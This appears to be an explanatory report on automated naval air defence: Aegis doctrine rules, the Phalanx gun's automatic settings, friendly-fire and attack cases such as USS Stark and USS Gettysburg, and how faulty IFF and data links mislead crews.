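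People can also preserve an early mistake. In Calfee's simulation, watchstanders become more confident in their first assessment of an aircraft, and less likely to change it, each time they look at it again. An expert watchstander's confidence starts at 30 points and rises by six with each look, so it takes ten looks to reach the ceiling of 85. Calfee found no experimental data on this effect and instead set the values after consulting air-defence experts.

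Identification errors can also favour an attacker. A statement that recognises airliners by height, speed and course will give the same neutral identity to a military aircraft that flies like one. If the firing rule selects only hostile tracks, that aircraft will not qualify, however close it comes, until its identity is corrected.

A drop-track statement can do even more damage, because it removes the track itself. Calfee describes it as a way to reduce the number of tracks that both the system and the crew have to process. Suppose a crew tired of false tracks from waves and birds drops everything slower than 55 m/s and below 150 m. The drone in the example, at 50 m/s and 100 m, then disappears from the display. The loose firing rule would have selected the drone, but it no longer receives the track, and the officers can't see the track to question it.

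Crews still need some way to clear false tracks from the screen. Calfee and Rowe give a "balanced" decision-maker up to 20 seconds to classify a contact, with an average of ten. At that average, 100 false tracks would take one officer almost 17 minutes. A safer rule would hide tracks only in a small area and for a limited time, and a supervisor could regularly switch it off to check what it had hidden.

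A rule can also become wrong when the threat changes. Calfee and Rowe model officers' judgement as a points system, in which course, speed, height, radar emissions, origin and IFF mode add to or subtract from a score. An aircraft with the same 460 points counts as neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. These thresholds reflect expert advice and naval practice at the time. A doctrine statement does not adjust to the threat level in this way unless the crew changes it. Conditions that suit a day of expected attack may be far too loose once the threat has passed, so each statement needs a date or an event at which someone reviews it.

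### Trying rules on simulated traffic

Calfee meant the simulation to help crews and staffs write doctrine as well as train, and its settings give an idea of how much testing a rule needs. At the highest traffic level, the program has a one in 50 chance of creating an aircraft each second, which averages 72 an hour. At the lowest hostile level, one in 20 of those aircraft is an enemy. At these settings, a standard five-hour run contains about 340 aircraft that the ship should not shoot at.

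If a rule wrongly selects one such aircraft in 1,000, about seven runs in ten will show no error, and a crew that tries the rule once would probably conclude it is safe. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the crew would need to see about 3,000 of these aircraft pass without a wrong selection, which takes nine runs.

Even nine clean runs would not show how an identification or drop-track rule changes what the firing rule selects, because Auto-Special is the only Aegis statement in Calfee's program. Uncertainty about such interactions was one reason Montgomery's interviewees gave for distrusting automatic fire. A test also covers only the failures its designers thought to include. To cover the example above, they would have to include a fighter that loses its transponder on the way home.

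### Revisions during the Red Sea fighting

From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked US warships in the Red Sea with a combination of missiles and drones, much like the mixture in the example. *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Fabey's report for the defence publisher Janes, includes accounts that Navy officials aboard warships in the area gave Janes in June 2024. They said that Aegis operators, engineers and analysts had adjusted radars and other Aegis equipment in real time. These teams, some on the ships and others in the United States, wanted the equipment to cope better with both the mixed attacks and local conditions.

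"Real-time" could mean anything from a changed setting to new software, and it doesn't specify a turnaround time. Crews can change a doctrine statement themselves, but new software has to come from shore. In 2021, Rear Admiral Druggan told CSIS that the Navy was making two significant upgrades a year to Baseline 9, then the newest version of Aegis in service. Engineers first tested each upgrade ashore, because a faulty one could put a ship at risk. They then had to test each ship's own configuration, since replaced parts leave small differences between ships. He added that the arrangement allowed faster changes when necessary. Any change during a deployment has to be made in much less than the usual six months, and the crew may have to check whether its existing doctrine statements still select the same tracks.

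The Navy also changed its tactics, and officials aboard the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower told Janes that they had used its aircraft to help defeat the attacks. Aircraft can destroy drones far from the ships, which saves the ships' missiles for faster targets. But when they fly back, they add friendly aircraft to the airspace where the ships are looking for low, slow attackers. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter there by mistake.

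### What Pentagon testers found

Even a well-written doctrine statement depends on working equipment, because it acts on what the radar finds, and a supervisor who has to stop a wrong shot relies on the display. *Aegis Modernization Program*, the fiscal 2025 review by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), reports continuing concerns about the hardware reliability and software stability of the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis Display System.

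DOT&E judged one recent version of Baseline 9, called CP 22-1, "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and concerns about availability. Suitability means that a crew can keep the system working in service. The findings on the effectiveness of CP 22-1, or how well it does its job, are in a classified report from March 2025.

In the same month, Navy testers tried another Baseline 9 version on the cruiser USS Chosin. The ship tracked targets, sometimes jointly with the destroyer USS Mustin over the CEC network, and the tests revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. Faults in Chosin's hull, machinery and electrical systems cut the test period short. The public text does not describe the performance problems, so it gives no evidence that any of them made a doctrine statement select the wrong track.

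DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2024 had already reported the same kinds of trouble with the display system and the SPY-1 radar. It recommended that the Navy correct them, and DOT&E repeated the recommendation a year later. In 2024 the Navy expected to finish operational testing of the Baseline 9 series in fiscal 2025. It now expects to finish in fiscal 2027, after adding another version to the series. Testing of Baseline 10, the version for ships with the newer SPY-6 radar, will take until fiscal 2028. In a flight test in March 2024, problems with that radar and with Aegis itself kept testers from collecting much of the data they had hoped for.

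Druggan told CSIS that a weapon system should be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of failure in a six-month deployment. At 90%, he said, a ship would spend about three weeks without its radar or combat system. DOT&E has not published an availability figure for CP 22-1, and the details are in the classified report.

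## Deciding when a close-in gun may fire by itself

Aegis crews can write detailed conditions for automatic fire, but with Phalanx, the gun that defends a ship at very short range, their main decision is when to switch automatic fire on. If they switch it on too late, a missile may hit the ship before anyone can use the gun. The gun may also hit friendly forces if the crew switches it on too early or while those forces are nearby.

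### How the gun works

The search radar on the Phalanx mount looks for objects approaching the ship, and the tracking radar follows the one that the gun will engage. The computer predicts where the target will be when the rounds arrive and aims there. Once the gun fires, the tracking radar also follows the rounds, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them and the target. This feedback, which engineers call a closed loop, makes the gun accurate, but it does not establish whether the target is hostile and works just as well against a friendly aircraft.

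The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Suppose it can hit a missile reliably only within 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in five seconds, during which the gun can fire up to 375 rounds. If an operator takes three of those seconds to approve the shot, the gun has time to fire only 150. A missile flying at 900 m/s would cover the distance in 1.7 seconds and hit the ship before the operator approved the shot.

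The operator can decide sooner if the radar shows the missile before it comes within range. If it appears at 5 km, the operator has about 12 seconds before the slower missile is within 1.5 km and about four before the faster one is. An operator can therefore approve fire against some missiles, provided they are at the console and ready to believe that an attack has begun.

The crew controls the gun's freedom through its settings. These are the ones that matter in the cases below and on USS Vincennes in 1988:

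| Setting | What the gun does | What a person must do before it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Has power but is not ready to engage | Change the setting |
| Manual | Tracks targets and sounds alarms | Order it to fire |
| Automatic with "hold fire" on | Is ready to engage but does not shoot | Release the hold |
| Automatic | Engages targets by itself | Nothing, though a person can stop it |

An unnamed official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that in manual the gun "would not have fired, but it should have provided alarms". A captain can therefore use the manual setting to get warnings from the gun without letting it shoot.

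### USS Stark: a gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has made public with most of the opinions blacked out. The times below come from his findings. The ranges at 20:58 and 21:07 come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the attack.

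| Local time | Distance to the aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Not yet on Stark's radar | The Phalanx operator left for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
| 20:58 | 70 nautical miles | Stark's radar detected the aircraft |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles | An operator asked to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer replied "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 nautical miles | The aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed |
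| 21:07 | 22.5 nautical miles | The pilot fired the first missile, and the tactical action officer noticed the turn |
| 21:08 | About 12 nautical miles | The pilot fired the second missile while Stark sent radio warnings |
| 21:09 | About 10 nautical miles | A fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft, and the first missile hit |

The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds after the first. Phalanx was on standby throughout.

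The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour. A radar plane had reported it, and at about 20:15 the captain told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. But the officer expected it to pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and the watch was preparing to collect data for the report that ships had to file after warning off an aircraft. According to the Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 such missions in nine months and passed over American ships every day. From experience, crews had come to expect no harm from these flights.

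The crew's orders did not require them to wait. Before the ship entered the Gulf, briefers had told its officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The rules of engagement stated that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

When the tactical action officer finally tried to prepare the ship, he had the captain called, but nobody answered in the captain's cabin, although Sharp found that the captain was there until the first missile hit. He also sent an ensign to the weapons control console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up first. Another sailor needed about 45 seconds to arm the launchers for chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. A lookout had seen a bright light at 21:07, which the watch first took for something on the surface. His later report of an inbound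 missile reached the bridge and a sailor on the phones in the combat information center, but not the tactical action officer.

The officers disagreed about which readiness condition the ship was in. The captain believed he had set "Condition III Yellow", while the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed they were in "Condition III White". According to the Naval Institute, the weapons control officer had left his console unprepared because of this belief.

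The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures its elevation. The captain did not report the fault up the chain of command, because a replacement part was on order and his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in "battle short", a mode that overrides protective shutdowns. The maintenance schedule also required the crew to fire the gun monthly for calibration, but they had last done so on 22 March, eight weeks earlier. They wrongly believed they could do this only in an approved gunnery area.

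It is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The Naval Institute argues that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship's side towards the attack. The turn mattered because the missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, near the limit of the gun's firing arc, but Stark never changed course. Sharp was more confident about the ship's defences as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. But the gun was miswired and overdue for calibration, and neither judgement proves that it would have hit two missiles half a minute apart.

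Stopping only the second missile might not have been enough. The Naval Institute attributes the casualties to the second, but Sharp's team found that the first did more damage because it carried burning fuel further into the ship, even though its warhead failed to explode.

Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had prepared to defend their ship without firing. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the ship. Its pilot may never have intended to attack, but these precautions would have had little downside either way.

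### USS Chancellorsville: a warning that nobody believed

On 16 November 2013, the cruiser USS Chancellorsville was practising against target drones off Point Mugu, California. Controllers ashore flew a 13-foot drone straight at the ship to imitate a missile and then ordered it to turn away, but it did not turn. The drone punched a three-foot hole in the ship and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*.

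This ship had its watch in place, but the crew ignored the weapons system's recommendation to fire at the drone. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved thought a collision extremely unlikely. Their "false confidence in the system" slowed them in recognising the problem and acting on it. The controllers had better reason to worry, because their equipment had failed or malfunctioned several times that day, but they went ahead and did not tell the ship's crew about the faults.

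The crew had also learned from their displays to discount the danger. On earlier runs, a drone's track "would coast and appear to be inbound to the ship even after turning outbound", according to a passage of the investigation quoted in Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019). A retired engineer who had worked on other tracking systems explained in a comment on the article that when a target turns sharply, the system may lose it and keep drawing the old course for a while in case the target reappears there. On the day of the accident, a drone that failed to turn would at first have looked much like the earlier ones that had turned.

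According to the investigation, as quoted by another reader of Navy Matters, many sailors believed that if Phalanx hit such a drone within 2 nautical miles, fragments would do significant damage to the ship. This was a reason not to use the gun late. The investigators recommended a technical study to find out whether the belief was true.

The published extracts give the time of impact but not the time of the missed turn, so the crew's decision time can only be estimated. At its top speed of 515 knots (about 265 m/s), the drone would cross the 2-nautical-mile line 14 seconds before impact. If it should have turned at 5 nautical miles, the crew would have had 35 seconds before it hit, but only 21 seconds to destroy it before it crossed that line and avoid the fragments. A misleading track would use up part of that time. The test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds after the drone struck.

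Harris took administrative action against the captain, the tactical action officer, the air-warfare coordinator and the combat system coordinator. He faulted the captain for not using every available tool to protect the ship. The crew could have agreed on a distance at which they would stop assuming that the drone would turn. A distance of 4 nautical miles, for example, would have given them 28 seconds before impact and 14 seconds before the drone came close enough for them to fear fragments. Leaving the gun in automatic for the whole exercise would have been a poor remedy, because it might have fired at drones that were behaving as planned.

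### When the gun hit friends

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions ashore with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that a British destroyer that afternoon saw smoke from an oil well blown up by Iraqi troops and warned the other ships of a probable missile. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships. Jarrett's crew had already set Phalanx to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

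The public record of this case is weaker than that of Stark. Fandom's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia entry, has the gun firing during a real missile attack at 04:52 that morning. In both accounts, the gun was in an automatic mode. If the War Zone's timing is right, the real attack a few hours earlier helps explain why the crew kept it in that mode.

On that account, the accident happened because the gun could not distinguish chaff from a missile and its crew had let it fire by itself with a friendly ship in the line of fire. Neither a malfunction nor the automatic setting alone caused it. Missouri's crew, responding to a false alarm, had launched the chaff that set off the gun.

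The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder on 4 June 1996 after an officer ordered its gun to fire. The aircraft was towing a target for gunnery practice some 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them. In early reports, a Japanese navy official suggested a mechanical problem (*JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). Japan's Defense Agency later blamed the gunnery officer for giving the order before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake (*HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

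Officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which determines how much the timing mattered. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 m long. At 340 knots, the target would have followed 23 seconds behind the aircraft in the first case and about 0.6 seconds in the second. An officer could wait for the aircraft to pass if the cable was long, but nobody could time an order to within 0.6 seconds, in which the gun would fire about 30 rounds.

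Human approval did not prevent this accident, because the officer approved the shot without checking what the gun would hit. The Navy has since fitted Phalanx with cameras that point along the barrel. These can help a crew identify a target by sight, as The War Zone notes, but someone must have time to look before the gun fires.

### Early, late or in one direction

If a captain enables automatic fire early, the ship's last defence no longer depends on an operator who may be away from the console, as on Stark. The risk of a wrong shot depends on what comes close to the ship. Phalanx endangers a much smaller area than Auto-Special, which can launch missiles at distant aircraft. At 21:02, Stark's displays showed the Mirage on course to pass 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) away, well outside the 1.5 km assumed above. In open water with no friendly ships or aircraft nearby, most objects that come within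 the gun's reach at missile speed are likely to be hostile, so the earlier comparison of wrong shots and late approvals favours automatic fire. It favours restraint when helicopters are landing, aircraft are towing targets or other ships are close.

Waiting protects friends for longer, but the captain must decide in advance what will end the wait. On Stark, the nominal range of the Exocet, 38 nautical miles, would have been a reasonable trigger. The Mirage was 43 nautical miles away at 21:03 and 32.5 at 21:05, so it came within that range at about 21:04, five minutes before the first impact. That was enough time to fill the empty seats, turn the ship and switch the gun from standby to manual. The crew could have kept automatic fire for a later sign, such as the Mirage's turn towards the ship or the missile launch. Someone in the combat information center would have needed permission to enable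 automatic fire without reaching the captain first.

Vincennes had its close-in gun set to automatic with "hold fire" on. This setting is a compromise. The crew only has to release the hold for the gun to fire, but someone must still recognise the attack first.

A captain can also limit automatic fire to directions where there are no friendly forces. A ship with a gun on each side, like Yūgiri, could put the one facing the threat in automatic and hold the other. This leaves a gap that a missile could come through unless another ship covers it, and the gap has to move as the ships do. A battleship 270 m long, seen side-on from 1 km away, fills about 15 degrees of the horizon. With a safety margin of 10 degrees on each side, the crew would have to block 35 degrees, about a tenth of the full circle. If one ship moves across the other's line of sight at 10 knots, it crosses the margin in about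 34 seconds. At 3 km that takes about 100 seconds, which gives the crew more time to move the blocked sector, though stray rounds may still carry that far.

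## Checking whether sensors and data links can be believed

A captain who holds back automatic fire until friendly aircraft are clear has to know where those aircraft are. The crew tracks them with radar, IFF replies and data links, any of which can fail without an obvious sign on the display. On the night of 21 December 2024, all three were impaired aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman for Houthi anti-ship missiles. They fired at two, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, and targeted a third without firing.

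The Navy released its investigation a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up and insisting when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention equipment, but the 152-page report describes weeks of equipment failures as well as human error.

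### The night of 21 December

The times below are in Zulu, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time, because press accounts disagree about local time. They come from Air Force Times, which does not give a time zone for the earlier events, though those times appear to be in Zulu too. The ship fired at about 02:25 on 22 December Yemen time, which is three hours ahead of Zulu.

| Zulu time | What happened |
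|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launched its planned attack on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 was down |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg reported an engagement, and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly markings on the supposed missile |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles, one at each of two fighters |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop |

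The strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week and had just carried out its first strike there, according to Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. Gettysburg, the cruiser responsible for the group's air defence, had rejoined it only three days earlier and took no part in planning the strike. The carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander did not fully approve it, and it did not reach every unit. Members of Gettysburg's watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return, according to the investigators' findings in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

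The Houthis then responded sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, so the plan for the aircraft's return no longer matched what was in the air. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this had "surprised" him, and he called his superiors with his concerns. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in The War Zone (TWZ) article *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. There were reports of more drones in the air, and Business Insider describes some confusion over whether the attack had ended.

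As the fighters flew back, Gettysburg was changing its watch, and the crew had to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage to land a helicopter. The ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and so was the radar on the carrier's E-2D Hawkeye surveillance plane. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The fighters still in the air appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship missiles.

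The crew of the first fighter saw the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The second crew sent several mayday calls and used the afterburners to outrun the next missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile deactivated before impact. Other outlets quote the investigation, in which the aviators said they saw its motor burn out before it missed and fell into the sea.

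A voice on the radio had meanwhile called, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It does not say who made the calls, but evidently it was not the battle watch captain, who ran the watch for the strike group's staff. Investigators found that for almost five minutes this officer neither cancelled the engagement nor ordered the ship to hold or cease fire.

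An order would have had to come within seconds to stop the second shot. But the delay also mattered for the third fighter, because only the crew's own restraint kept Gettysburg from firing at it.

### How the equipment misled the crew

Watchstanders told investigators, in testimony that TWZ quotes, that IFF replies on the display could be stale and that replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted military mode, sometimes did not appear. The system also failed to match IFF replies to the tracks that ships shared over CEC. Another fault produced "spiral tracks", which the published passage does not explain.

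In the first three cases, the fighter's transponder may have answered the query correctly while the ship failed to display the reply or attach it to the right track. A pilot who checked the transponder would then have found nothing wrong, so only someone on the ship could have discovered the fault.

Link 16 should have given the crew another way to recognise the fighters, because each aircraft on the network reports its own position and identity. But the ship had repeatedly lost the link in the preceding days and hours, and these position reports were faulty. With both IFF and the position reports deficient, the ship was not properly tracking aircraft and might misidentify them, says Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

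Reduced radar coverage could also mislead the crew by making an approaching fighter appear as suddenly as a sea-skimming missile. Suppose a fighter is 60 km away when the ship stops searching in its direction, and it flies towards the ship at 150 m/s for five minutes. When the full search resumes, the fighter is 15 km away and appears on the display as a new track. A sea-skimming missile would first appear at about 25 km, by the earlier horizon estimate. The public accounts don't give the length or direction of Gettysburg's radar gap, but full coverage returned only shortly before the ship fired.

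Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, so the ship's age does not explain these faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but also lists the malfunctions of the IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar among the causes. The first statement cannot mean that the sensors were sound, and perhaps refers only to the missile and its launcher.

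Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, which affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. But crew members did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group left the IFF faults largely unaddressed. The operators who came on watch that night did not know IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working.

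Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that, as a further safeguard, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply. The press accounts of the investigation do not confirm this. If it is true, the safeguard still depends on the ship recognising the reply, so a fault that left a fighter marked "unknown" could also have allowed the launch.

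### What a missing reply proves

A missile never replies to IFF, so the meaning of a missing reply depends on how often the equipment misses friendly aircraft. Suppose that, before checking IFF, a crew has reason to think a track is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. A missing reply makes a missile more likely, but the more often the equipment misses friendly aircraft, the less the crew should change its estimate. The ten-to-one ratio is invented for illustration, since the real failure rates are not public.

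In a hypothetical set of 1,100 such tracks, 1,000 are friends and 100 are missiles. A healthy IFF system misses 2% of friends, so 20 friends and all 100 missiles give no reply, and 83% of the 120 silent tracks are hostile. If a fault makes the system miss 30% of friends, 300 friends are silent along with the 100 missiles, and only 25% of the silent tracks are hostile.

The display looks the same whether or not the equipment is faulty, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will conclude that a silent track is probably a missile when it is probably a friend. Even with healthy equipment, one silent track in six is a friend, so silence alone would be a poor reason to fire.

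The general formula is short. If a track is F times as likely to be friendly as hostile before the IFF check, and the system misses a share q of friends, then

chance that a silent track is hostile = 1 / (1 + F × q)

A crew that suspects a fault in IFF can treat silence as weaker evidence without first proving the fault. It can average the two miss rates, weighted by how likely a fault is. With a one in five chance that IFF is faulty, the expected miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, and the chance that a silent track is hostile falls to 57%.

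The starting odds matter even more than the fault. On Gettysburg, people believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and anyone who believes that will start with very different odds:

| Odds before the IFF check | Chance that a silent track is hostile, healthy IFF | Chance that a silent track is hostile, faulty IFF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 that it is friendly | 83% | 25% |
| Even | 98% | 77% |
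| 10 to 1 that it is hostile | 99.8% | 97% |

In the bottom row, knowing about the IFF fault hardly changes the answer. So warning the new watch about IFF might not have saved the fighter if they still believed that no friendly aircraft were in the air. They needed to know both that the equipment was faulty and that aircraft were still returning.

Two failed systems can also seem to confirm each other. Suppose a healthy Link 16 misses the position reports of 5% of friends and a degraded one misses 60%. If the starting odds are 10 to 1 that the track is friendly and a crew believes both systems are healthy, a track that neither system reports as friendly looks 99% likely to be hostile. If both are faulty, the true figure is 36%. The calculation assumes the two systems fail independently. If a single fault can silence both, the lack of a second report is even weaker evidence that the track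 is hostile.

### The finding against the captain

Investigators placed most of the blame on the commanding officer. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. According to The Washington Times, the investigation report refers to "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The press accounts do not list them, so outsiders cannot judge how clear they were or how quickly someone could have put them together.

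In the passage that TWZ quotes, the investigators held that the captain could have understood and mitigated both the deficient systems and the poor proficiency of the watch, though they did not blame him for the faulty equipment itself. That standard is reasonable because a captain can demand a report on IFF before relying on it. He also knew that commanders had reassigned aircraft that night, which gave him a reason to ask how many were still flying.

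But the same investigators wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him regain a good one. Fatigue may have contributed. If his operators told him that all aircraft were back and that IFF was working, his conclusion followed from the table above, but the accounts don't establish exactly what they told him.

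A Navy surface warfare officer told reporters that the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so the fault was probably not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. This comparison is rough because nobody has published how often other ships faced silent friendly aircraft just after an attack. A German warship also misidentified an aircraft there in February 2024, when it fired at an American MQ-9 drone. Business Insider reports that only a malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

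The captain had little control over how much time his ship spent with the group. Gettysburg had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist. A strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to say "that does not work" and try something else. With more practice together, the group might have discovered that IFF replies did not match shared tracks, or that the cruiser did not receive the air wing's return plan.

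Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed the investigation. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given its equipment and proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged more questioning and better backup. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Task & Purpose reports that they judged watchstanders across the group to have had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

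The finding that the captain should not have fired is credible, but it does not fully explain the accident. Another captain with the same faulty display, uninformed watch and missing plan could have made the same mistake. The investigators concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the accident.

### Repairs, retraining and what the Navy withheld

A senior surface warfare officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million by December 2025 to correct the Aegis deficiencies. The officer said the Navy had worked with industry to fix the IFF software but was still "on a path to burn down that technical debt", so the repairs were not complete across the fleet. The Pentagon testers' concerns about Aegis software are another reason for caution, though they do not link these concerns to this IFF fault in their public report.

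The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under its Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. According to Breaking Defense, the Navy set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from mishaps into training. A senior Navy official told reporters that he could not claim "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything, and that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. None of these announcements includes a measured result, such as how often ships now lose IFF or how quickly a new watch learns of a fault.

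The public version of the report hides the names of those involved, any punishments and many of the conclusions. It is the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy released that day. A senior officer defended this, saying he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world". Some of the aircrew had already circulated their accounts among squadron mates, and a third party posted them online. Investigators wrote that the aviators were upset that there seemed to be little accountability or effort to prevent a repetition.

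It is also unclear whether the Navy fired Captain Justin Hodges for cause. Air Force Times reports that he "was relieved" in January 2025, but naval officers also use "relieved" for a routine handover. The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the report does not say whether he was fired.

None of the published accounts gives the engagement mode. The investigators' references to the captain's "decision to engage" suggest that a person ordered each shot, perhaps with Aegis in Auto SM. The ship targeted the third fighter but did not fire, which fits this reading. However, someone could have stopped an automatic engagement, and "decision" could loosely describe leaving Auto-Special on. The evidence favours a human order but does not prove it. If a person did order each shot, requiring human approval did not protect the fighters, because the person giving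 approval relied on the same false picture.

### Checks before trusting an identity

A watch team can make some of these checks before anything appears on the display, when it has time to investigate a bad result. The checks in the table are based on the failures on Gettysburg.

| Check | When to make it | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Report the current state of IFF, Link 16, CEC and radar coverage to the oncoming watch | At every change of watch and after every fault | New operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning |
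| Query aircraft already known to be friendly | Regularly, and after every repair or restart | Working transponders may have seemed silent |
| Ask the carrier how many aircraft are still flying | While aircraft are returning | The crew believed that all of them had landed |
| Find out whether the radar was searching where a new track appeared | As soon as the track appears | A returning fighter could have looked like a missile appearing at close range |
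| Ask another unit how it identifies the track, and from which sensor | Before firing, if time allows | Someone on the strike group's staff saw friendly markings |

At the change of watch, the outgoing supervisor should report which IFF functions work, when they were last tested and against which aircraft. "IFF is up" is too vague, because a system can be switched on and sending queries but fail to display Mode 5 replies. The oncoming supervisor should repeat the report to the tactical action officer, and both should know which doctrine statements depend on a friendly reply. If there is a fault, the crew may need to suspend those statements until it is repaired.

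Aircraft that the crew has already identified by sight or voice are good for testing IFF. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 5% chance that IFF has the fault in the earlier example. If one known friend fails to show a reply, the chance of a fault rises to 44%. If a second also fails, it rises to 92%. Two missing replies are therefore enough to justify immediately warning everyone on watch.

Replies from friends give weaker reassurance, because the faulty system still displays 70% of them. If the crew starts with an even chance that IFF is faulty, three successful replies reduce it to 27%, and ten to about 3%. This assumes that the replies fail independently, but an intermittent fault can disappear during the test and return afterwards. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats an unattributed claim that the ship's identification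 systems broke down 11 times a day. The figure is weak evidence, but at that rate they would fail about every two hours, and a test at the start of a watch would soon be out of date.

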